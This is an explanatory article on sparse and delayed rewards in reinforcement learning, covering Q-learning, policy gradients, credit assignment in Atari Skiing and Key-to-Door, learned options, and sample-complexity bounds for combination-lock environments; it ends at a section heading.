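# Sparse rewards and hard exploration in reinforcement learning

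## Why an agent learns nothing when reward is rare

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that were followed by higher rewards. Nobody tells it which action was right, whereas in supervised learning every training example comes with its answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics problems.

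Reinforcement learning depends on the agent receiving rewards, but in many tasks rewards are rare. A robot may earn a single point when it closes a drawer, or a coding agent when its code passes every test. Every earlier action earns zero. The agent may never reach the reward, or it may reach it after hundreds of actions with no indication of which ones mattered.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells in a row, with a charger in cell 5. The *state* is the cell the robot is in. The robot has two *actions*, left and right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the *episode*, which is one complete attempt. Every other move earns 0. The robot's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

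The robot should prefer earlier rewards, so a discount factor (0.9, say) reduces the reward by a tenth for each extra move it takes to reach. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the *return* as the sum of discounted rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. A robot that walks straight to the charger collects its reward on the fourth move, so its return from the start is 0.9³, or 0.729. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. For the straight walk, the values of cells 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A robot that knew the best achievable action values could pick the action with the higher value in each cell.

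It has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, γ the discount factor, s′ the new state and α a step size between 0 and 1. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is how much better or worse the move turned out than the old estimate. The robot can choose its moves with the *epsilon-greedy* rule. It acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random.

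If every estimate starts at zero, the robot's move from cell 1 to cell 2 leaves the table unchanged. The reward, the best estimate in cell 2 and the old estimate are all 0, so the bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The same holds for every move until the robot finds the charger. Since all the actions tie, even the greedy choice is random, and the robot walks at random whatever the value of ε. The table first changes when the robot steps into cell 5, which makes the bracket 1 and raises the estimate for moving right in cell 4 to α.

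(The zeros matter. Had the designer started every estimate at 1, each fruitless move would have lowered an entry and tilted the robot towards actions it had tried less. That is already a crude method of exploration.)

With five cells, none of this does much harm, because a random walk from cell 1 reaches the charger after 20 moves on average. With 100 cells, the average is 9,900 moves. If each episode also stops after 200 moves, the random robot will reach the charger in fewer than one episode in a billion, even though the task is just as simple to describe and the best policy is still "go right". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes a worse environment, where the number of attempts that epsilon-greedy needs grows exponentially with the length of the task.

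### The same zero in other algorithms

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the policy directly. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, computes its update from an episode in a form that Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, write as

g = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken at step t, and Gₜ is the return from that step on. The gradient term is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that action more likely, and the return says how strongly to push and with which sign. If the return is zero, the product is zero. If every episode in a batch returns zero, the whole update is zero.

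Many current algorithms subtract a baseline from the return or use a critic, a second network that predicts returns. Those predictions are imperfect, so the updates can be non-zero even when no reward arrives. Kumar and colleagues point out that such updates need not lead towards actions that earn reward.

Language models have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, reports a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps without any bug. The training method compared each attempt with the others in its group. The base model could not do the task at all, so every attempt scored zero and there were no differences from which to compute a gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in four algorithms, including REINFORCE, a prompt for which the model never produces a correct answer contributes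 no gradient, because the update vanishes when every sampled return equals the average. By the same reasoning, a prompt that the model always answers correctly contributes nothing to a method that subtracts the group average.

### Kinds of reward

A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step, and is often nonzero only when the agent completes the task. A *dense reward* gives informative feedback at most steps. In the corridor, a reward equal to minus the distance to the charger would be dense.

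The word "informative" is doing real work in that definition, as Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, show with a simple trick. Take any sparse reward and add the same positive constant to it at every step. The reward is now never zero, and the agent is no better off, because the constant arrives whatever it does. Q-learning would fill its table with numbers, but the numbers for left and right would end up equally high. (The argument needs episodes of fixed length. In the corridor, where reaching the charger ends the episode, a bonus of 1 per move would teach the robot to stay away from the charger.)

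An *outcome reward* comes once, at the end of an attempt, and depends only on the result. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) identifies two problems with it. The signal becomes diluted over time, so it only weakly affects states far from the end, and exploration is harder because the agent gets no feedback during the attempt.

A *deceptive reward* is worse than no reward, because its short-term gains lead the agent away from the best solution. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. Survivors are few, so the reward for finding them is sparse. If the designer also adds a penalty for damage to the robot, it may learn to stay put, because early exploration is much more likely to cause damage than to find a survivor. A similar problem occurs in the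 Atari game Pitfall, which has 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms and many actions that lose the agent a few points. Standard agents learn to stand still or pace back and forth near the start.

Designers still want sparse rewards because a goal such as "find survivors and tell us their location" is easier to state than the steps towards it. A reward based only on the final result also has few terms that designers can get wrong.

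### Finding the reward and knowing what earned it

Arumugam and colleagues separate two problems that people often group together as sparsity. Before the first reward, the agent needs *exploration* to find something worth learning from. It then faces *credit assignment*, which means working out which of its earlier actions caused the reward.

Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor wanders for 60 moves before it reaches the charger. It has found the reward, but all 60 moves preceded it, so REINFORCE weights them all by a positive return and makes them all more likely, including the moves to the left. The useful moves become more likely than the others only over many episodes. Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small environment in which only the first action affects the outcome. The agent makes more choices before the episode ends,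 and the final reward doesn't show which one mattered. According to Foster and Rakhlin, the problem can be solved only because the agent observes the intermediate states and rewards as well as the total. With the total alone, it could only compare whole policies.

Better credit assignment does little for an agent that never finds a reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods of training a language model on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Two of them, VinePPO and Progress Rewards, assign credit to each intermediate step by running fresh continuations from it and counting how many succeed. The model never earned a reward under any of the four methods, and its final success rate was zero in every case. The researchers ran the two credit-assignment methods for about five times as long as the others, in case they were slow, but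 the result was the same. When every continuation fails, these methods give every step the same score, so the model can't learn which steps are better.

In a second setting, where the base model started with a success rate of about 20 percent, all the methods solved the task. VinePPO needed fewer iterations than Dr. GRPO, one of the simpler methods. So careful credit assignment helped, but only when the model already succeeded occasionally.

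### Rare for whom?

That result also suggests that whether a reward is sparse depends on both the task and the agent. If a task gives a single reward at the end, a beginner that succeeds once in a million attempts will succeed in about one of every thousand batches of 1,000 attempts. An agent that succeeds one time in five will succeed at least once in 83 percent of batches of only eight, with the same reward function and checking procedure.

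Arumugam and colleagues build this dependence into a formal definition. They ask how much the agent's choice of action in a state reveals about the return that follows:

I(A; Z | S) = average of KL( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) )

Here Z is the return, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The quantity compares the returns that follow a particular action with the returns that follow the state in general, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits. A task is *information-sparse* if this quantity stays below some small number for every policy that learning might start from. It is practically zero for the random robot in the 100-cell corridor, because the return is zero whichever way the robot turns, but not for a robot that starts beside the charger.

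An agent can also lose a reward that it used to find. Kumar and colleagues trained bidders in a simulated auction where any bid above 5 wins, and started them with bids around 10, so they won nearly every time. The most profitable bid is just above 5, so learning pushed the bids down towards that threshold. An update that overshot it left the bidder losing auction after auction, with zero returns and little to guide it back up. In one configuration, which trained a policy together with a critic, all three runs improved and then fell to near-zero reward for the rest of training. Rare reward was probably not the whole cause, since the critic had also learned badly wrong values near the one collapse they examined closely. Kumar and colleagues distinguish this failure from the classical sparse-reward problem because reward was easy to find at the start, but it is still good evidence that changes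 to a policy can make a plentiful reward almost disappear.

Chess has a sparse reward, with one result after dozens of moves. A beginner would lose every game against a grandmaster, and an agent learns as little from a reward that is always −1 as from one that is always 0. In *self-play*, where the agent plays against itself or a copy, even an untrained agent wins some games. Labelle's *Statistics on random chess games* reports a simulation of 29.28 billion games of purely random legal moves, in which 15.46 percent ended in checkmate, split almost evenly between White (7.734 percent) and Black (7.729 percent). Two players who know only the rules therefore produce many wins and losses. AlphaZero, the program introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started from random play of this kind and reached a superhuman level over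 millions of games. Learning can therefore still take a very large number of games even when the reward arrives often enough to learn from.

The opponent improves along with the agent, so the games stay competitive. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, argue that opponents of equal skill make an environment the right difficulty for an agent at any level. Studies differ on how closely the opponent should match the current agent. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, got its best results from opponents that used the agent's current policy. Bansal and colleagues found that training against the latest opponent let one side get too far ahead, and that randomly chosen older versions worked better.

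Self-play does not solve the problem of rare reward if random behaviour never wins a match. Bansal and colleagues trained simulated four-legged and humanoid bodies in contests such as a race to opposite goals. The winner got +1000 and the loser −1000, and if neither reached its goal, both got −1000. Bodies that cannot yet walk do not reach the goal, so match after match would end in the same −1000, giving the agents no information about which actions were better. The researchers therefore added a dense reward for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and gradually replaced it with the reward for the match result. A typical run needed the dense reward for only the first 10 to 15 percent of training.

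## Tracing a late reward back to the actions that earned it

An agent that has found a reward can still take a very long time to learn from it. The standard example is the Atari game Skiing, in which the player steers a skier downhill through gates and tries to reach the bottom quickly. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the skier's time, but the game adds these penalties only at the finish.

*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) notes that the agent receives a small negative reward at every step for the time that has passed, and all the gate penalties together at the end. A near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, and a random one about 1,300. Summaries of the game, such as the one by Pignatelli and colleagues, often say less exactly that the agent receives nothing until the end.

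Finding the reward is easy here, since even an agent that moves at random reaches the bottom and receives the penalties. The agent still has to work out which few of its hundreds of moves made it miss a gate. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) lists −4,336 for average human play and −10,386 for the best earlier agent. That comparison covers only results with *sticky actions*, a test rule under which the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 so that memorised sequences fail. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists about −17,098 for random play and −3,272 as the best possible score.

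### Discounting

A common discount factor for Atari games is 0.99, which reduces the weight of a reward 500 steps away to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. When the agent is at the top of the slope, a five-second penalty applied at the bottom for missing the first gate therefore counts for about 0.03 seconds. One step of the game lasts a fifteenth of a second, or about 0.07 seconds, so missing the gate lowers the agent's discounted return less than wasting a single step does.

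Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, give a rule of thumb for choosing the discount factor γ. A reward 1/(1 − γ) steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight, so a γ of 0.99 suits delays of around 100 steps. By the same rule, the Atari game Skiing needs a γ of at least 0.998.

Even that may be too low, because discounting can make it profitable to dawdle. A penalty of five seconds costs as much as 75 steps of elapsed time. If the skier waits one more step before the finish, it pays for that step, but the discounted penalty shrinks by a fraction 1 − γ. With m missed gates, waiting pays whenever

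75 · m · (1 − γ) > 1

At γ = 0.99, two missed gates are enough to make dawdling worthwhile. At 0.998 it takes seven, and at 0.9998 it takes 67, far more than the course has. Dawdling also makes the episode longer, which puts the early gates even further from their penalties. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* describes this problem and avoids it with a discount factor of about 0.9998. Its agent averaged −3,697, better than the human figure. A standard deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) with the same settings scored −29,751, far worse than random play. The tests did not use sticky actions, and the researchers had tuned the discount factor in a way that favoured Skiing, so they did not claim a fair win over more general agents.

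A high discount factor also adds random variation to each return, because more future rewards count toward it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that an existing agent, R2D2, beat the human score on Skiing with a factor of 0.9999 but became very unstable when they used that factor on every game. Their agent, Agent57, chose among factors from 0.99 to 0.9999 for each game. It passed the human benchmark on 51 of 57 games within 5 billion frames. Skiing was the last game it passed, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed, and the researchers attribute this delay to the high variance of the returns.

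### One-step updates

Even if the designer reduces discounting enough for a late reward to matter, Q-learning still has to move that reward back through the states, because it corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next state. Updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*.

Take the robot in the five-cell corridor again, with a step size α of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose that it happens to walk straight to the charger in every episode. If it updates its table in order of play, its estimates for moving right develop like this:

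| After episode | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the second episode, the robot leaves cell 2 before it has learned anything about cell 3, so the estimate for cell 2 stays at zero. The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one cell per episode. On a path of 500 steps, the first state would keep its initial estimate for 499 successful episodes, and its first change would be very small.

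(The order of updates matters a good deal. An agent that stored the episode and replayed it backwards from the charger would change all four estimates in one pass. Deep Q-networks do store and replay their experience, though usually in random order.)

### One return for many actions

An agent can avoid this slow propagation by waiting until the episode ends and using the whole return, as REINFORCE does. The first update after the episode then credits the first action with the reward, but the return used for that update also includes the effects of every other action in the episode.

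Suppose an episode consists of N independent choices. The good action in each is worth +1 and the bad one −1, and the agent receives only the total, at the end. At first it chooses at random. Up to a constant factor, REINFORCE then pushes the first choice, a₁, by

a₁ · (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) = 1 + a₁ · (a₂ + … + a_N)

The 1 on the right is the correct push towards the good action. The other term is noise from the remaining choices. It averages zero, but its variance is N − 1, so it grows with the number of actions that share the reward. The standard deviation of the noise is about 4.4 with 20 choices and about 22 with 500. To reduce it to half the size of the signal, the agent has to average over 76 episodes with 20 choices and 1,996 with 500. If each choice had its own immediate reward and the agent credited that reward only to that choice, this noise would be absent.

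*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on delayed reward in the game Catch, where the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a seven-by-seven grid to catch falling balls. IMPALA, a standard agent, learned the game easily when each catch immediately earned 1 point. The researchers then held back the same points until the end of each 20-ball episode and left the game otherwise unchanged. IMPALA now averaged 13 catches out of 20 after 200 million steps. Even that required a discount factor of 0.99, whereas 0.90 had been enough with immediate points.

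### Between one step and the whole episode

Most practical agents use something in between. An *n-step return* adds up the next n rewards and then bootstraps from the estimated value V of the state the agent has reached:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ)

An n-step return gives the one-step update when n = 1 and the whole return when n is as long as the episode. A three-step return moves a reward back three states per episode, so the reward reaches the start of a 500-step path after about 167 successful episodes instead of 500.

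The choice of n trades *bias* against *variance*. Bias is systematic error, which here comes from inaccurate estimates in V. In the second episode of the corridor example, the robot's estimate for cell 4 was still too low, so it updated cell 3 towards 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 instead of the true value of 0.9. A larger n relies less on such estimates, but it increases variance because it includes more real rewards, each of which depends on chance and on the agent's other actions.

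*Eligibility traces* blend all these lengths. The agent keeps a marker for every recently visited state, and each new prediction error corrects all the marked states. The marker fades by a factor γλ per step, where λ is a setting between 0 (the one-step update) and 1 (the whole return). With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a state visited 20 steps ago gets about a tenth of the correction, and one visited 500 steps ago gets practically none. Traces therefore give the most credit to recent actions, which is often reasonable but is wrong when a skier misses a gate at the top of a slope and is penalized only at the bottom.

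### The key, the apples and the door

In some tasks, unrelated activity separates the decisive action from its reward. In their 2018 preprint, *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, Hung and colleagues describe a task they built called Key-to-Door, which an agent plays in simulated rooms from a first-person view. In the first phase, the agent can pick up a key, which gives no reward. In the second, it collects apples, each of which gives a reward. In the third, it meets a locked door with a reward behind it, and the door opens only if the agent has the key. The standard apple phase lasts 30 seconds, so at 15 steps a second, about 450 steps separate the key from the door.

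The researchers varied how much the apple reward fluctuated from episode to episode. When it fluctuated little, even a fairly simple agent with a recurrent network and no discounting learned to fetch the key. The same agent did worse as the fluctuations grew, so the delay alone did not explain its failure. The apples added noise to the return of every action in the first phase, and the agent could not pick out the small difference that the key made.

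The pattern was the same in a related task, where the agent must first look for a coloured square that it will need to recognise later. Agents with high discount factors learned the task when the apples were worth nothing, learned it slowly when each apple was worth one point, and failed when each was worth five. The usual remedy is to average over larger batches, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the variance.

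Hung and colleagues proposed a different remedy, Temporal Value Transport. Their agent stores memories of what it has seen and retrieves them when it predicts future reward. If it retrieves a memory strongly enough while it stands at the door, the algorithm adds a share of the value it predicts there to the reward at the remembered moment. The agent then learns about the key almost as if picking it up had earned an immediate reward, and the extra reward does not include the apples in between. Only the agent with this mechanism learned to pick up the key reliably. In the first phase, the variance of its returns was nearly a hundred times lower than that of the undiscounted returns.

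Raposo and colleagues use a related idea, training a network to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states. The agent then receives a state's estimated contribution as a bonus as soon as it enters that state. With this bonus, IMPALA caught all 20 balls in the delayed version of Catch. It also reached human level on Skiing in 25 times fewer steps than Agent57, whereas IMPALA without the bonus failed. The comparison with Agent57 uses each agent's best run, so it provides little evidence of how reliably the method works.

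When an agent retrieves an irrelevant memory, value goes to the wrong moment. Temporal Value Transport did slightly worse than the same agent without it on one task that needed no long-range credit. Both methods also need a reward to trace before they can start. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the first points require a long and precise sequence of moves, Temporal Value Transport was never triggered.

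### Rare rewards and uninformative returns

In Skiing, the agent receives a small negative reward at every step, and in Key-to-Door it spends half a minute collecting apples for reward, so rewards are frequent in both tasks. This fits the claim of Arumugam and colleagues that credit assignment is hard when returns carry little information about actions, which can happen even when rewards are frequent.

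In the example with N choices, the return carries less information about the first choice as N grows. With one choice, the return identifies the agent's action exactly, which is one bit of information. With 20 choices, it carries roughly 0.04 bits about the first choice, and with 500, roughly 0.0014 bits. Adding the constant bonus described earlier would not change these figures.

In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors, then walks down a corridor for 500 steps with no further decisions before it receives a reward of 1 or 0. Although the only reward comes at the end, the return still provides one full bit of information about which door was right. An agent that learns from whole returns without discounting would solve the task in a few episodes.

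An agent with one-step updates would still need about 500 episodes, because it has to pass the reward back along the corridor. The measure describes how much can be learned from the returns, but an algorithm may be slow to learn it. The measure is also an average, which can hide a problem with a single action. In Key-to-Door, the apple-picking actions carry a good deal of information about the return, so the average could be high even though picking up the key carries almost none. The problem is visible only in the measure for that particular action, before averaging. The paper by Arumugam and colleagues is theoretical and leaves open how a learning algorithm should use such measures.

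A reward for getting closer to the goal helps because it makes the returns differ between actions from the start. But the designer has to choose that reward well. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes adding a reward in the game Skiing based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add another reward for speed.

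### Choosing skills instead of single moves

Another remedy that Arumugam and colleagues discuss is to change the agent's choices and keep the reward the same. An *option* is a skill that takes several steps, such as climbing down a ladder, but that the agent selects as one decision. Formally, it is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. If an agent covers a 500-step path with ten-step options, and treats each option as a single step when it updates its estimates, credit for the reward has to pass back through only 50 decisions.

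Designers have usually had to supply the options by hand. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns options from the screen while it plays. One network learns features of the game that change slowly, such as which part of a room the character is in. A second network turns each of five such features into two options, one that increases the feature and one that decreases it. The main network estimates the value of these ten options and the 18 ordinary joystick actions, and picks the one with the highest estimate. To keep the options from targeting changes that the agent can't influence, such as passing traffic, the first network must also predict the agent's own actions from the screen.

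Lintunen and Machado show that a handful of these options, run one after another, can take the character to the key in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Without options, reaching the key takes about 70 separate decisions. The example shows what the options can do more than what happens in a typical episode, because during training an option stops with probability 0.2 at every step. It therefore lasts five steps on average, and 70 steps would take about 14 options.

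Wayfarer always uses three-step returns, even when an option runs longer, so it doesn't get the full benefit of the ten-step calculation above either. Lintunen and Machado argue that the options still help with credit assignment, because directed movement brings the agent to the reward in fewer steps.

They tested the effect by removing parts of the agent and training each version for 100 million frames on ten difficult Atari games. Without options, the median score relative to human play fell by a factor of about 2.5. Options could have helped with exploration, credit assignment or both, so a more informative comparison is with a version that used them only to explore. This version sometimes picked an option at random but learned values only for ordinary actions. It did clearly worse than the full agent overall, although it remained competitive on the games that are hardest to explore.

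However, this version also explored differently from the full agent. Wayfarer normally explores by adding learned noise to its value estimates, but the version without option values used the epsilon-greedy rule. When the researchers gave both versions the epsilon-greedy rule, learning option values brought only a slight improvement, which they call plausible. Most of the gap may therefore have come from the method of exploration. The experiments used only three runs per game, and Lintunen and Machado describe the support for their claims about what options do as "anecdotal evidence".

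Skiing gives another reason for doubt. Its main difficulty is credit assignment rather than exploration, so options should help there. Yet Wayfarer scored about −29,700, far below random play, although it matched or beat strong agents across the ten games overall. With its discount factor of 0.99, missing two gates is enough for the agent to get a higher discounted return by skiing slowly.

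## The combination lock: how many attempts exploration needs

A robot that turns the wrong way in the corridor can return to its previous cell on its next move. Theorists use a stricter environment, the *combination lock*, to study how many attempts exploration can take.

The lock has H steps and two buttons. At each step, one button is correct. A correct press moves the agent to the next position, and a wrong press jams the lock for the rest of the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 if all H presses were correct, and 0 otherwise.

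An agent that has never seen a reward has no reason to prefer either button. If it presses at random, its chance of opening the lock in one episode is

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ᴴ

and the average number of episodes before it succeeds is the inverse, 2ᴴ. With 20 steps, that is 1,048,576 episodes. With 50 steps, it is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, which would take almost 36 years at a million episodes per second. Faster computers help very little, since a thousandfold increase in speed pays for only ten more steps.

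### Going where something is untried

Now suppose the agent can see its position and whether the lock has jammed. It remembers where each press led, and in every episode it takes the known route to a position with an untried button and presses that button.

In the first episode, the agent might press the left button at position 1. If the lock jams, the right button must be correct there, so in the next episode the agent presses right, reaches position 2 and tries a button there. Each position has only one wrong button, and each failed episode reveals a new one, so the agent can fail at most H times on a lock with H positions. It opens the 20-step lock by its 21st episode and the 50-step lock by its 51st.

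A similar argument works for any environment with S states and A actions where every action has a fixed result in each state. If each episode tries at least one new action in some state, the agent runs out of new actions to try within S × A episodes. The 20-step lock has 21 states (20 positions and one jammed state) and two actions, so the limit is 42 episodes.

Both agents face the same sparse reward, so the exponential number of attempts comes from undirected exploration, which ignores what the agent has already learned about the states.

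The second agent doesn't use the reward while it explores, which is called *reward-free exploration*. It could follow the same rule before anyone had decided where to put the charger, and later use its map to work out the best route to any location. This can be wasteful when the reward is close to the start, because the agent maps the whole building anyway.

### The first proofs

Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the search time of Q-learning without any initial bias can grow exponentially with the depth of the state space. In the class of tasks he analysed, search time grew at most linearly with the number of states if the agent received feedback on its actions from a critic or could watch another agent.

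In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) replied that the agent doesn't need help, because a small change to the task or to the starting estimates makes the same problems tractable. A later version, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, describes the change to the task as a penalty for every action.

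A constant penalty gives the agent no information about the task, but if the estimates start at zero, it has the same effect as the high starting estimates in the corridor example. Actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't.

When actions have random results, a single try is not enough, and the agent has to repeat each action until it can estimate the probabilities. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh showed in 1998, with an algorithm called E3, that the number of attempts can still be polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the size of the problem and not exponentially. The annotated list *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz with the same result for a method that adds uncertainty to the observed rewards. Their algorithm, R-MAX, treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it paid the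 highest possible reward, and then plans the best route under that assumption. Either the assumption is right and the agent collects the reward, or the agent learns something that corrects it. This principle is called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. (Posterior sampling, the subject of the next section, directs exploration in a different way.)

### What no algorithm can avoid

These algorithms give upper limits on the number of attempts. A *minimax lower bound* gives the number that even the best algorithm needs in the environment that is hardest for it. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bound for episodes of fixed length. Leaving out constants and a detail of the logarithm, the number of episodes is at least

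S · A · H² / ε² × ln(1/δ)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The agent must find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with a probability of failure of at most δ.

Their hard environment first sends the agent to one of many states at random. From there, each action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step, or to a bad state, which gives none. Each action has a nearly even chance of reaching the good state, but one action, different in each state, has a slightly better chance than the others. Reaching the good state yields a total reward of about H, so raising the probability of reaching it by ε/H adds about ε to the expected reward. Detecting that difference in probability takes roughly (H/ε)² tries. With 20 steps (H = 20)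 and ε = 1, the difference is 5 percentage points, which takes about 400 tries to detect. The agent has to repeat this for every action in every state, which gives the factor S · A.

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved a bound with H³ in place of H² for environments whose rules can change from one step to the next. In their example, the agent waits in a starting state for as long as it chooses, then walks down a branching tree to a leaf and picks an action. One action at one leaf slightly raises the odds of reaching the good state, but only at one moment. The agent must compare about H · S · A combinations of moment, leaf and action, and each takes about (H/ε)² tries.

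Their theorem includes the constant, 1/3456, so the bound can be calculated for specific problems. With 18 states, two actions, 20 steps, an ε of 0.5 and a δ of 0.05, the agent needs at least about 1,000 episodes on average. Doubling the number of steps to 40 multiplies this minimum by eight, while it multiplies the number of episodes random play needs on the lock by about a million.

Neither formula contains a term for how often the reward arrives. Rewards are plentiful in both hard environments, since about half of all episodes reach the good state. Dann and Brunskill assume that the agent knows the reward function in advance, so it has to learn where its actions lead. The 20-step lock has a much sparser reward, yet an agent that remembers its states needs only 21 episodes, because nothing in the lock is random and one try of each button is enough.

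### When nothing shows before the end

Suppose the agent can't see the lock's display, so it can't tell whether the lock has jammed. Each failed episode then rules out one sequence of presses without showing which of the others is correct. After trying n different sequences, in any order, the agent has opened the lock with probability n/2ᴴ. For the 20-step lock, it needs 524,288 episodes for an even chance of success.

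Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any algorithm, there is a deterministic environment in which it needs about Aᴴ/2 episodes to have an even chance of finding the best policy. Trying the action sequences one by one does about as well as any algorithm can in that environment.

Uncovering the display helps only if the agent sees the same states again. If the display showed only the list of buttons pressed so far, every sequence would produce a different display. The number of states would then be about 2ᴴ, and a limit of S × A episodes would no longer help. On the original lock, every mistake leads to the same jammed state, so a single jam at position 1 rules out half of all sequences.

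Many practical tasks are closer to the uninformative display. A robot's camera almost never produces exactly the same image twice, and a program that an agent is editing rarely returns to an earlier version. The agent has to recognise when different observations call for the same action, usually by using a neural network. Bounds based on the number of states do not apply directly, so theorists have looked for other measures of difficulty.

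### Outcome rewards that add up and outcome rewards that don't

One such measure is *coverability*, the smallest number C for which, at each step, one fixed distribution over states and actions gives every pair at least 1/C of the highest probability any policy could give it. For the visible lock, it is at most 4 at any length, because at each step the agent is either at the current position or jammed, with two buttons in each case. Coverability describes the environment and does not measure how good the agent's starting policy is. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare an agent that sees the reward for each step with an agent that sees only one number at the end, equal on average to the sum of those rewards.

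When coverability is small, learning from outcome rewards takes little extra data. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues needs about C · d · H³/ε² episodes, where d measures how complicated the candidate value and reward functions are, and the total reward is scaled to between 0 and 1. This is about H times the known bound for a comparable algorithm with per-step rewards. After each round of episodes, the algorithm searches for a reward function and a value function that together fit the data, favoring pairs that predict a high return. It then follows the corresponding policy for part of an episode before switching to a fixed reference policy, repeating this for every possible switching point.

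Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward function first and exploring afterwards can fail completely. A wrong reward function may keep the agent in places where it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

Their guarantee limits the number of episodes, not the amount of computation, and the optimisation at each round may be impractical. The guarantee requires a set of candidate functions that contains good approximations to the true ones and satisfies a further technical condition.

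Chen and colleagues also construct tasks where outcome rewards are exponentially worse than per-step rewards. The tasks have only two steps, so their length can't explain the difference, and the agent knows in advance where its actions lead. The reward depends on d unknown numbers. Rewards after each step reveal a simple structure, and about d²/ε² episodes are enough. The total hides this structure, which makes the task as hard as a known problem where the reward is flat except in a narrow range of directions. The number of directions to check grows exponentially with d, and so does the number of episodes.

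Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find a similar divide for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes instead of exploring. If each episode has one label equal on average to the sum of its step rewards, about H⁴/ε² episodes are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If the label is instead 1 only when every step succeeded, the agent may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, even when actions have fixed results and the episodes cover the relevant states and actions well.

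A sum of per-step scores changes a little whenever one step improves, but an all-or-nothing label usually stays at 0. If each of 20 steps independently succeeded half the time, only about one episode in a million would be labeled 1. The rest would be labeled 0, whether they failed at one step or at ten.

### Starting from the middle

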